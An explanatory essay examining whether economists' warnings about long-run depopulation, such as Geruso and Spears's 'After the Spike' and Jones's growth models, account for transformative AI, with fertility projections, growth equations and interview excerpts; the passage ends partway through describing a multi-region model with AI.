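# Does Research on Long-Run Population Decline Assume Away Transformative AI?

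## The projected fall in world population and the question AI raises

World population is a little over 8 billion and still growing, but annual births have already peaked, and demographers expect the total to start falling within this century. If births then stay below deaths for generations, the result is depopulation, a sustained fall with no obvious point at which it would stop. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, both at the University of Texas at Austin, argued against letting this happen in their 2025 book *After the Spike*. A large part of their argument is that fewer people would make fewer discoveries. Critics reply that artificial intelligence will soon make the discoveries instead, so the number of people will stop mattering much for progress.

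### Fertility, replacement and the peak

The fertility rate is the average number of children per woman. In *With a Whimper*, a 2023 draft chapter, Geruso and Spears explain why the rate that separates population growth from decline is slightly above two. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women must have about 205 children to have 100 daughters, plus one or two more to make up for early deaths. The usual replacement figure is therefore 2.05 to 2.1, and it is higher where many children die.

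The world's average fertility rate has fallen from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 now, and two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is below 2. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* gives 2025 rates of about 1.5 to 1.6 for the United States, Britain and France, 1 for China and 0.8 for South Korea, compared with 5.9 for Somalia and Chad. Sub-Saharan Africa is the one large region still well above replacement, and fertility is falling there too.

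A population can keep growing for decades after its fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children and because people live longer. Births therefore peak well before population does. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, Spears puts the peak in births at 2012, with about 146 million babies; the earlier chapter gives 2014, but the difference doesn't matter here. The UN (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then dip slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives the UN's peak year as 2084, with world fertility falling below 2.1 around 2050.

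A newer analysis projects a much earlier population peak. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that global fertility is probably already below the replacement rate. They fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950, separating the trend that all countries share from each country's own trend. The shared component peaked in 1978. Fertility is now falling because of the country trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports their finding that 37 countries recently recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%, and their forecast that world population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

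They put replacement for the world as a whole near 2.20, because of child deaths in poor countries, and the world's fertility rate is about the same. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists current estimates from 2.2 to 2.29, and notes that civil registration of births is only 77% complete across 194 countries. The gap between replacement and actual fertility is smaller than the error in measuring them, so their conclusion needs the word "probably". Still, the missing births suggest that the UN's projected peak is more likely to be too late than too early.

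### The Spike

How fast the population falls after the peak depends on where fertility settles. Geruso and Spears take 1.66 as their example, the US rate in 2020. Quite ordinary families produce this rate. Nine women average about 1.66 children if one has none, two have one, five have two and one has three. Yet 1.66 is only 81% of the replacement rate of 2.05, so each generation is about 19% smaller than the last. At that rate, the population shrinks by a third in two generations and halves in a little over three, or roughly once a century.

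Geruso and Spears project population with a cohort-component model, which follows each year's newborns as they age, have children and die. They adopt the UN's path to 2100 and then let every country's fertility drift to 1.66 over the following few decades. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) presents the underlying work. In this scenario, fewer than 30 billion people remain to be born, compared with about 120 billion born so far, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

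If each generation is 19% smaller than the last, the total number of future births is finite, even over an open-ended future. The generations form a geometric series whose sum is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times its first term. If the first generation after 2100 has 3.5 billion births, that generation and all its descendants total between 18 and 19 billion. Births between now and 2100 add roughly another 10 billion.

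On a graph of births per year across human history, the curve climbs almost vertically and then drops almost as steeply. This is the spike of the book's title. Its shape depends surprisingly little on the exact fertility rate, as the chapter's alternative scenarios show (the second column is simple division by 2.05):

| Long-run fertility rate | Each generation smaller by | Share of all human births already past | Births fall below 10 million a year |
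|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 12% | 77% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 19% | 82% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 85% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 41% | 86% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 51% | 86% | 2270 |

Ten million births a year is about 7% of the current number, and the world last had so few around 800 BCE. Geruso and Spears chose this figure arbitrarily to mark a point at which it might become hard to sustain a complex economy and to survive a disaster.

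All of this depends on fertility staying low. The two economists present 1.66 as an illustration, not a prediction, and concede that "there is something silly about following the projection down forever." Other long-range projections show how much the fertility assumption matters. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, describes new work by Samir KC, a demographer there. In KC's central scenario, fertility converges to 1.75 and the world has about 4.2 billion people in 2300, 58% fewer than in 2100. Across KC's four scenarios, the 2300 population ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

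Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková's probabilistic forecast gives a 90% chance that world fertility will still be below replacement in 2300, a figure Geruso and Spears rely on. But *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater 2023) reports that the same forecast has a median of 7.5 billion people in 2300, not far below the present total. One can accept that low fertility will probably last and still expect a much slower decline than the Spike, at least for the first two centuries.

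Olivia Nater works for Population Connection, a campaign group that would welcome a smaller world population. In *Population collapse?*, Nater (2025) objects that a version of the graph in the *New York Times* made the fall look like imminent extinction, when even the 1.66 scenario leaves about 2 billion people in 2400, as many as were alive around 1930. Her complaint about the graph's scale is fair, but it doesn't address the rate of decline. A population of 2 billion that is still halving every century is in a different position from one that is holding steady.

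### Whether fertility will recover

The first reason to doubt that fertility will recover is that no country has yet managed a recovery. The best test uses completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. Annual rates can mislead because they dip when women postpone births and jump when a government bonus brings births forward. Geruso and Spears count 27 countries with good records where completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 in cohorts born since 1950. In none has it risen back above 2. It is 1.8 in Canada, 1.5 in Taiwan and 1.4 in Japan. Geruso and Spears report the same finding in their later survey, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), and add that policies to encourage births can change annual rates considerably while barely changing how many children women have over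 their lives.

Zero out of 27 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The countries share many influences, so they are not 27 independent trials, and the women belong to only a generation or two. The record is still strong evidence against a quick, automatic return to two children, but much weaker evidence about fertility in 2200.

The main theoretical case for a recovery is selection. Children of large families tend to have larger families themselves, so high-fertility groups should make up a growing share of the population until they dominate it. This effect could be strong, but it depends on how many children stay in the group. Suppose a group is 1% of the population and has four children per woman, while everyone else has 1.66. If all its children stay, the group nearly doubles each generation as the rest of the population shrinks, and it becomes a majority in a little over five generations.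 If half of them leave for the majority's way of life, the group barely replaces itself.

The evidence suggests that such groups mostly do not keep both their high birth rates and their children as members. In *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, including Geruso and Spears, reject the selection argument for human populations. In India, fertility has fallen in all sixteen of the groups that Geruso and Spears compare by education, region and religion, and the gaps between them have narrowed. In *Making the Case for People* (Oppenheimer 2025), an interview with the two economists, Spears points to the Catholics of Quebec, who commonly had six to nine children in the middle of the twentieth century and now resemble their neighbours. The chapter also cites an estimate that differences between high- and low-fertility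 families raise average fertility by about 4% in populations with fewer than three children per woman, which would raise an average of 1.66 to 1.73. A small group that did keep its birth rate and its children could still have a major global effect eventually, but in one simulation this took around seven centuries.

There are other reasons to expect some recovery. Nater points to surveys in which most people say they want two children, and infers that better social support would let them have the families they want. This is plausible, but even if most people want two, the average can still be below two. And Sweden, Denmark and Finland provide generously for parents but have lower fertility than the United States. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound as people have the children they postponed, and little more "short of a large change in society".

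That last qualification is hard to dismiss, because nobody has a theory of the decline that fits all the facts. It began before modern contraception, and it has reached religious and secular countries, and places where few women work outside the home. Without knowing the cause, one cannot rule out that it will change. Anne Goujon, who directs IIASA's population programme, says in Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* that demographers are "groping in the dark". Persistent low fertility seems most likely for the next century or so, and a serious possibility after that. The date of any recovery also matters, since at a fertility rate of 1.66 each century of delay halves the size at which the population could later settle.

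### The case for people, and the AI objection

Spears directs the Population Wellbeing Initiative, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin that published the 2023 chapter as a working paper. Nater writes that the group began with a $10 million grant from Elon Musk, who campaigns for higher birth rates, and faults the press for leaving this out. Nater also acknowledges that Spears defends free choice about family size and does not share Musk's enthusiasm for large families. Readers may reasonably want to know about the grant, but they can check the projections regardless of who paid for them.

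Spears and Geruso favour stabilisation, a long-run world population that neither grows nor shrinks, whatever its size. They give three main reasons for preferring it to depopulation. First, people make discoveries that everyone else can use, so a larger population should have more knowledge and higher living standards. Second, many goods have a fixed cost, which stays the same however many people use them, and a larger population divides that cost among more people. Third, good lives are valuable in themselves, so a future with fewer of them is missing something even if nobody in it is worse off.

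Some demographers dispute the economic part of this. Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz argue that societies can thrive with fewer births if they invest in education and adapt their social security systems, as summarised in IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?* (2026). Their argument concerns how well people can adjust. The objection from AI goes further, since on that view people will not remain the main source of ideas and labour.

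Transformative AI means AI that can do most research and other work, with an economic effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. On the UN's path, the world will still have more than 10 billion people in 2100, and the steep decline in the Spike comes later. If transformative AI arrives this century, the critics say, machines will be doing the research by the time of that decline, and their number will depend on how many chips and power stations the economy can build, whatever happens to the birth rate. The warning that a smaller population in 2300 will run short of ideas depends on ideas still coming from people then. That is an assumption about technology over nearly three centuries, and demographic evidence provides no support for it.

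Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick acknowledge in their closing remarks that AI could change the trends they describe. The objection most directly challenges the argument from new ideas. It is weaker against the argument from the value of additional lives, because that value does not depend on whether people or AI produce the inventions.

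## Why fewer people could mean fewer new ideas

The argument that fewer people could mean fewer new ideas starts from a difference between ideas and ordinary goods. Only one person at a time can use a computer, so a million workers need a million computers. But once a programmer has written a spreadsheet program, a million workers can use it. Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Calculus, the design of a vaccine and the assembly line are also ideas in this sense.

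### How people raise income per person

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied since the 1990s what this property implies for economic growth. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), he summarizes the theory: income per person depends on ideas, which depend on people.

Workers have to divide machines among themselves but can all use the same ideas, so income depends on the number of machines per person and the total stock of ideas. Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for work on this point, saw that this affects how economies grow. Suppose a company builds an exact copy of its car factory, with as many workers and the same machines. It can expect to make twice as many cars without designing the car again. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles.

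People find new ideas, so more researchers, inventors and company founders should find more of them. Because ideas spread across borders, the population that matters is the combined population of all the countries that produce them. Japan's population is shrinking, for example, but its living standards draw on discoveries from everywhere. So the theory does not predict that shrinking countries will fall behind growing ones, and comparing countries is a poor way to test it.

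Each further gain also seems to take more effort than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides productivity growth by the number of researchers, estimated from spending on research and other intellectual property and from the pay of highly educated workers. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has not risen, and growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Gains per researcher fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease.

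Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, combines these steps in one equation:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, N is the number of people and α is a constant. Jones assumes for simplicity that anyone may come up with an idea while working, so N measures both population and research effort. The exponent λ gives the returns to more researchers. It is 1 if twice as many people find twice as many new ideas, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and the number of people stays the same, doubling the stock of ideas cuts its growth rate to an eighth. Jones measures ideas by their effect on output, so income per person rises in proportion to A.

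In a growing population, the two forces can balance. Growth stays constant if N^λ rises as fast as A^β. When the population grows at rate n, N^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of ideas, so the two are equal when ideas grow at a long-run rate of λn/β. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a population growing by 1% a year, ideas and incomes grow by a third of a percent a year. This is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which lasting growth in income per person requires lasting growth in research effort.

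### What happens when the population shrinks

A constant population keeps finding ideas, but more and more slowly. Growth in living standards falls towards zero, but they still rise without limit. If the population shrinks, living standards have a ceiling, for the same reason that the number of future births in the Spike is finite.

Each year, research adds an amount to A^β that is proportional to N^λ. If the population shrinks at rate η, those additions shrink at rate λη, and all of them together add up to the first year's addition divided by λη. Measured against today's A^β, the first year's addition is βg0, where g0 is the current growth rate of ideas. The stock of ideas therefore stops rising at

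ceiling ÷ today's stock = (1 + βg0/(λη))^(1/β)

If λ = 1, β = 3 and ideas are now growing at 1% a year, a population that shrinks by 1% a year puts the ceiling at the cube root of 4, or about 1.59 times today's stock of ideas. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, the ceiling is the cube root of 7, or about 1.91. Geruso and Spears project in the Spike that the population will halve each century, a decline of about 0.7% a year, which gives a ceiling of 1.74. The table applies Jones's equations to four populations, with today's stock of ideas set to 1.

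| Population | After 100 years | After 300 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 1.83 | 3.88 | No limit |
| Constant | 1.59 | 2.15 | No limit |
| Shrinks 0.5% a year | 1.50 | 1.78 | 1.91 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

A population that shrinks by 1% a year forever will do only as much work in total as today's population would do in a century. It therefore ends up with the same stock of ideas that a constant population would have after a hundred years.

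After a century, people in the fast-shrinking world are about 10% poorer than people in a world with a constant population. After three centuries they are 27% poorer, and the gap keeps widening. If the model is roughly right, the generations who live through the first century of depopulation lose fairly little from having fewer new ideas, and most of the loss falls on people who live much later.

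There is still a ceiling under other plausible parameter values, but its height changes. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, which fit the historical evidence about equally well, a decline of 1% a year gives a ceiling of 1.91 instead of 1.59, so Jones puts long-run income 60 to 90% above today's. He also estimates that the stock of ideas takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its long-run level. That range matches a decline of 0.5% a year; at 1%, his formula gives roughly 50 to 75 years. All these calculations start when the population begins to decline, so they don't include anything people discover before then.

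Living standards in this model stagnate at a level above today's. The loss is the further progress that a larger population would have made. Living standards would fall only if the model also assumed that societies lose knowledge. Jones notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, incomes would decline along with the population. The economist Michael Kremer described a small-scale case in Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years, though he thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. A world of 2 billion people with good records is not much like Tasmania, so stagnation seems the more sensible baseline.

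A shrinking population does not by itself keep capital per person growing, because machines and buildings wear out at 3 to 5% a year or more, while the population shrinks by 1% or less. If those left by a larger generation lasted forever, each survivor would have more of them and incomes would keep rising.

### The cost of waiting

Jones then lets parents in the model choose how many children to have. They value having descendants but ignore the benefit of their children's ideas to strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for families as a whole. He compares their choices with those of an imaginary planner who shares their values but also counts this benefit. Jones sets the model's numbers so that parents' choices make the population shrink by 0.5% a year. The planner would choose population growth of 1.16% a year, and income per person would rise by 0.43% a year indefinitely.

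A society that adopts the planner's policy soon enough gets this outcome. If it waits until idea growth has slowed to about 0.1% a year, the best policy changes and leads to a shrinking population and stagnation. By then the stock of knowledge is so large relative to the population that a few more people would increase it by almost nothing in percentage terms. The planner's remaining reasons for wanting children are the parents' own, and those support too few births to maintain the population. Once the planner prefers a shrinking population, income per person can rise only another 31%.

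Jones's equations also imply that, if idea growth starts at 1% a year, the best policy changes after about 240 years of population decline, when the population is about 30% of its starting size. That is a long time, but low fertility could last that long.

Past the turning point in Jones's model, higher birth rates are still possible but no longer worthwhile, on a measure of welfare that counts only what a representative family values. Jones acknowledges that "optimal" has no single meaning when the number of people varies, and someone who values additional lives for their own sake would put the turning point later or deny that there is one. The planner's path is also hard to picture as a policy, because people would spend 46% of their time raising children, compared with an eighth when parents choose for themselves. And if ideas are hard enough to find, the growing path disappears and the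 planner prefers a shrinking population from the start. Jones has shown that delay could close off a better future, but the threshold depends heavily on his assumptions.

### Where past growth came from

If the theory is right, all growth in living standards in the long run comes from population growth. Yet population growth explains little of the growth that rich countries have actually had. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones divides up the roughly 2% a year by which US income per person has grown since the 1950s:

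| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More research per head of population | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

The economy makes better use of workers partly because discrimination has declined. In 1960, white men made up 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers. By 2010 their share had fallen to 60%, and many talented people who would once have been kept out were doing jobs that suited them.

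Jones reconciles the theory with the record by noting that every source of growth except a rising population has a limit. Schooling rose by nearly a year per decade through most of the twentieth century, and each extra year raises a worker's productivity by about 6%. But people cannot spend their whole lives in school, and each recent generation of Americans has stayed there little longer than the one before. The share of people in research cannot exceed 100%, and once a country uses its workers and capital as well as possible, it has no more waste to remove. Such changes raise the level of income and can add to growth for decades, but they stop adding to it once they reach their limits.

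The 0.3 points attributed to population rest partly on an assumption. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Jones assumes that λ/β, the long-run effect of people on ideas, is one third. He multiplies it by labour-force growth of 1% a year and attributes the rest of the growth in ideas to research intensity. Studies of migration have found stronger effects, between 0.7 and 1.3, which would attribute more of the growth to population. Jones suspects that these estimates are too high for the world as a whole, because some of a region's gain from new arrivals may be another region's loss.

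Taken at face value, the growth accounting implies that depopulation would cause only a small part of the eventual slowdown. Even if the population grew by 1% a year for ever, US growth would fall from 2% to about 0.3% once every other source of growth ran out, so 85% of the slowdown would happen without any fall in population. Stabilising the population would not prevent the slowdown either, since growth with a constant population slows towards zero. Depopulation would remove the last few tenths of a point and also put a ceiling on total growth.

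### People who could do research but don't

Research intensity contributed more than twice as much as population growth, and it could still rise a great deal. Jones cites OECD figures showing fewer than 10 million full-time researchers in a world of more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, but until recently they were too poor to contribute much to frontier research. Women made up only 4% of US inventors in 1976 and 12% in 2020. Jones reports an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth over the next century, as much as population growth has been adding. Children who grow up around inventors are also more likely to become inventors, and girls and children from poor neighbourhoods get less of this exposure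 even when their mathematics scores are as good as other children's.

This reserve is large enough to matter in the model. Jones thinks it is easy to imagine the number of researchers per person rising by as much as sevenfold as the world develops. If a sevenfold rise happened at once, the ceiling for a population shrinking by 1% a year would rise from 1.59 to about 2.8 times today's stock of ideas. If it happened gradually, it could keep the total number of researchers constant for almost 200 years while the population fell by 1% a year, or for about 280 years at the slower rate of the Spike.

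The warning looks weakest on this premise, at least for the next few centuries. A world with half as many people might well do more research than today's if it properly trained its talented girls and poor children. Training them would also be a more direct remedy for a shortage of ideas in 2150 than raising birth rates.

The reserve of potential researchers may add less than its size suggests. Official counts miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of company, so the true share of people doing research may already be higher and have less room to rise. The people best suited to research are also more likely to be doing it already, so the seventh million researchers will probably discover less than the first million. Growth in research employment has also slowed, from 4.1% a year in the OECD countries between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8% a year between 2003 and 2018. Adding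 China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but it is not clear how much Chinese research in those years produced ideas new to the world and how much was catching up.

Better education does not permanently solve this problem either. It could only do so if the same number of years at school gave each generation a larger gain than the last, in proportion to what its parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for this. Instead, a fixed length of schooling makes researchers better by a fixed amount. Using untapped talent can postpone the ceiling and raise it, but that talent eventually runs out if the population keeps shrinking.

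### How far to trust the evidence on β

Estimates of β range widely. Jones gives about 0.2 for computer chips, 3 for the US economy as a whole, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The estimate for chips is low despite an 18-fold increase in researchers because chip density grew so quickly, by about 35% a year. An economy that shifted towards fields like computing could therefore have a lower β than the US economy had over the last century. The US estimate also covers only the 1930s to the 2010s. It is good evidence that ideas have been getting harder to find, but much weaker evidence about how quickly they will get harder to find in 2300.

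Researchers also dispute what the historical figures measure. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks the patents of all US firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research spending have risen on average. Firms that patent more still grow more productive, but their growth apart from patenting has declined. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay on an earlier draft of the same work, puts the rise at about 50% since 1977, with enough variation that it might not be real. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, have tripled per research dollar.

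On this view, Bloom and colleagues were wrong to infer the number of ideas from the growth of output. If farmers are slow to buy a better seed, yields stagnate even though researchers have developed it. Asterisk blames markets in which more productive firms no longer win customers from less productive ones as easily as they once did.

Patents are a poor measure of ideas too. Most firms never patent anything, manufacturing accounts for more than 70% of US corporate patents but under a tenth of jobs, and changes in the law mean a 2020 patent is not equivalent to a 1980 one. Bloom and colleagues also define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The criticism does not overturn the evidence that growth now takes far more research than it once did. It does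 affect what to expect next, because a government can repair a badly working market, and β would then be lower than the historical figures imply.

A lower β would be a reason to worry more about depopulation, however, because each person would be more productive as a researcher. Even if ideas did not get harder to find at all, a population shrinking by 1% a year would never have more than 2.72 times today's stock of ideas. After a century, it would be 31% poorer than a constant population, compared with 10% when β is 3.

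*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds capital and research spending to a framework that includes a version of Jones's equation as a special case. In this fuller model, long-run growth still depends on how fast the population grows. The paper also shows that an economy can swing between high and low innovation, instead of settling into steady growth, if existing knowledge makes discovery difficult enough and old knowledge goes out of date. It presents this as a theoretical stress test and gives no particular reason to expect such swings.

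So the ceiling depends on research effort eventually shrinking along with the population, not on the exact value of β. Drawing on unused talent can only delay it. Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that AI might break the link between population and research effort.

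## What depopulation researchers say about AI

There is no AI in Jones's equations, yet he says in his conclusion that AI could overturn their main result. Whether this counts as assuming AI away depends on what the phrase means. A researcher might do any of four things:

- leave AI out of a model
- state results that hold only if AI does not change things
- judge that transformative AI is unlikely or will come slowly
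- argue that AI would not alter the conclusion even if it came

Every model leaves out nearly everything, so leaving out AI is a mistake only when an author draws a conclusion that AI could overturn and doesn't mention that exception. An author who does mention it has made a correct but limited claim, which is of little use if the exception is likely to apply. An author who expects AI to be slow, or to make no difference, has taken a position on AI rather than ignored it, though that position may be wrong.

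### Where the objection comes from

The objection that AI could offset population decline grew out of the same theory as the warnings about that decline. The physicist Heinz von Foerster modelled a world in which more people produce better technology and better technology supports more people. If a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, growth keeps speeding up and the population becomes infinite on a definite date, which von Foerster's equations put in 2026. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) attributes the failure of these equations to the slowdown in population growth during the 1960s. He accepts that progress has depended on the number of people, but suggests that AI could restart the acceleration by turning money into researchers.

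Alexander wrote directly about falling birth rates in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Part of his argument does not involve AI. He estimates, very roughly, that science needs ten times as many researchers each century to keep up its pace. By his estimate, if the number of researchers did not grow, science would move at a tenth of its present speed by 2100. A 30% fall in population would reduce that to 7%, and he finds it hard to worry about the difference.

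He mainly argues that the world will probably go through a technological singularity before 2100, most likely because of AI, by which he means a change so profound that speculating about what comes afterwards is pointless. He gives a 5 to 10% chance that the world goes through neither this nor a similar upheaval from genetic engineering, and concludes that "2100 is not a real year". His argument goes much further than the objection that machines will do the research, and would count equally against worrying about sea levels or pension deficits in 2100. One can reject it and still accept the narrower objection.

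The narrower version came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, in response to Geruso and Spears's 2023 draft chapter. *How do longtermists respond to "With a Whimper"* predicts that AI will take over much of innovation even without reaching human-level general intelligence, so that technology could advance at a pace no longer tied to population. A commenter adds that AI might itself count as population "in whatever sense matters". A colleague of Geruso and Spears defended the projections without discussing AI research, but was replying to another commenter who hadn't raised it.

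Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, reviewed *After the Spike* favourably and asked readers whether depopulation is bad. One commenter argued that if human-level AI arrives and "doesn't kill us all", people could hand over most productive and creative work to it, and a larger population would lose its advantage. Another expected AI to make up for the growth lost to a modest fall in population, but still thought a rapid fall would be bad.

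None of these critics offers a model of their own. Most state the objection in a sentence or two, and Jones discusses it about as briefly.

### Jones's exception and the longtermist chapter

Jones leaves AI out of the model in his 2022 paper and says at the end that the result depends on this omission. In his 2023 remarks on the outlook for growth, he lists AI as something that could speed up growth while slower population growth holds it back.

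Geruso and Spears leave out this exception when they cite Jones. In section 3 of their draft chapter for a volume on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, they report that Jones has worked out mathematically how "technological progress and economic growth could end" if humanity depopulates. In a footnote, they mostly say that things could be worse than in Jones's model, because societies have to spend effort on keeping old knowledge usable. They allow that better information technology might more than make up for the losses, but add, "Or, maybe not." This is close to the AI objection but not the same, since storing what people already know is different from discovering something new.

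The draft mentions AI in several other places, none of which describe AI doing scientific research. The introduction lists "losing a war with AI" among possible catastrophes, next to pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids. In section 2, Geruso and Spears use destructive AI as an example of a risk that longtermists take seriously without being certain of it, and ask them to treat low fertility the same way. In section 3, they imagine "synthetic nannies" who help raise children, and intelligences outside human bodies that do the "living and feeling that matters". The conclusion returns to this last idea and describes humanity being succeeded by artificial intelligences capable of wellbeing.

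The passage in section 3 most relevant to the objection is about timing. The two economists write that humanity may be racing towards "a technologically enabled superabundance", but that "depopulation could win the race". They ask whether anyone should be confident that the technologies they have just described will arrive within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has spiralled downwards. They do not forecast that AI will be slow, and say they are confident only of the arithmetic of low fertility. But they assume that human scientists must finish developing advanced technology, and do not consider that AI might start contributing to the research partway through.

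Oxford University Press has since published the chapter. Geruso's *Depopulation and Longtermism*, an overview he wrote for an essay competition, does not mention AI. It also omits the draft's contrast between ending with a bang and ending with a whimper, which brought in the war with AI. It keeps the warning about timing, that longtermists should not be confident that a much smaller population would still reach whatever future they hope for. A short overview can easily leave out a point that a chapter makes, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the published chapter discusses AI. The overview does establish that the published chapter, like the draft, concentrates on material living standards and mostly sets aside the value of additional lives. Both versions therefore rely on the part of the case that AI most directly threatens.

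### *After the Spike* and the 2025 interviews

The graph that gives *After the Spike* its title follows from an assumption about births, which Spears and Geruso state in Lit Hub's extract from the book. Machines that do research would not change this arithmetic. They do matter to the book's claim that a smaller population would make slower progress, and interviewers asked Spears about this at least twice in 2025.

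James Pethokoukis, who hosts the podcast *Faster, Please!*, suggested that AI-powered robots would do much of the work and that the remaining scientists would have AI research assistants. Spears answered that this "makes the scientists more important", because technologies have often complemented human work, and losing people matters more if each person gets more done. This reply was easy to make because Pethokoukis had assumed that the scientists would keep their jobs. When Pethokoukis suggested that there might be plenty of technology to supply the workers who remain, Spears objected to the word "plenty". He cares whether people are making as much progress as they could, and he sees no level at which living standards are good enough.

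On Hear This Idea, Fin Moorhouse asked Spears what case for people would be left if AI largely replaced human researchers. Moorhouse works at Forethought, a research organisation whose own podcast concentrates on transformative AI. Spears gave three answers: fewer people would mean fewer good experiences, people create demand for the things that others want, and AI might turn out to need people as partners. He himself asked whether AI is in fact on that last path, and answered "I don't know".

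Spears conceded that if AI can come up with the ideas, people may not be needed to do so. He called the goodness of good lives his most important argument, and said he wouldn't have written the book if he didn't think it was a core reason to prefer stabilisation. He is therefore claiming that stabilisation would still be preferable with transformative AI, though partly for different reasons from the ones that most of the economics discusses.

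In the same interview, Spears expressed doubt about the speed of AI, but only in automating childcare. He gave no date for AI research. Moorhouse had asked whether cheap automated childcare would raise birth rates. Spears agreed that it conceivably could, if robots did everything from changing a child to packing its lunch, but he found it hard to see this happening on a "foreseeable timeline". He also wondered whether AI would give people new ways to be happy that compete with having children.

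### Projections of births and population

The UN's demographers choose likely paths for birth rates, death rates and migration, then calculate the future population from them. AI is not a separate input, so it could change the result only by changing one of those three. The objection from AI research does not apply to the UN's total, because that total is not a prediction about innovation.

These projections have been fairly accurate over a few decades, because most of the people who will become parents in that time have already been born. Geruso and Spears note that the UN's 1990 projection for 2025 missed by 3.6%, and its 1968 projection for 2000 by 4.6%. Distant dates are harder to project, and the UN's figures for them have changed within a few years for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) finds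 that the UN's 2024 projection of world population in 2100 is 8.9% lower than its 2017 projection.

Researchers who project population past 2100 have to make their own assumptions. Geruso and Spears assume fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Benzell and his co-authors extend the UN's figures by holding the number of births in every country constant from 2100, and the population still falls until at least 2150 because large older generations die. Neither extension includes any effect of AI on births. Leaving it out is reasonable for illustrating what low fertility would do, but makes the projections a poor basis for forecasting what will happen in 2300.

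*Terra Incognita*, the September 2026 working paper that puts the population peak around 2056, depends less on assumptions about AI than the Spike does. Its most striking conclusion, that world fertility is probably already below replacement, is about the present, so later advances in AI can't make it false. Its forecast of the peak looks about thirty years ahead, while the Spike looks ahead for centuries. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick do extrapolate past fertility trends, but they qualify their forecasts with a brief caveat about AI in the closing remarks.

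### A model with AI in it

Benzell and his co-authors put automation and AI into the model itself. They divide the world into 17 regions with people of every age up to 100, who work, save and retire, and they solve more than three million equations to find wages, taxes and interest rates through the century. Births, deaths and migration follow the UN. Output in each region depends on capital and on three kinds of worker:

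output = A × K^a × H^b × M^c × L^d

K is capital, and H, M and L are high-, middle- and low-skilled labour. A is overall productivity. The exponents add up to 1, and each is the share of income that goes to its input. In the model, AI raises *a*, capital's share, in the most advanced technology available, at one of three speeds. The percentages below are for the United States.

| | Capital | High-skilled | Middle-skilled | Low-skilled |
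|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2050, recent trends continue | 37 | 27 | 21 | 16 |
| 2050, accelerated AI | 44 | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| 2050, transformative AI | 60 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

A region adopts the new technology only if doing so raises its output, which happens where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. Rich regions therefore tend to adopt first, and some poor ones never do.

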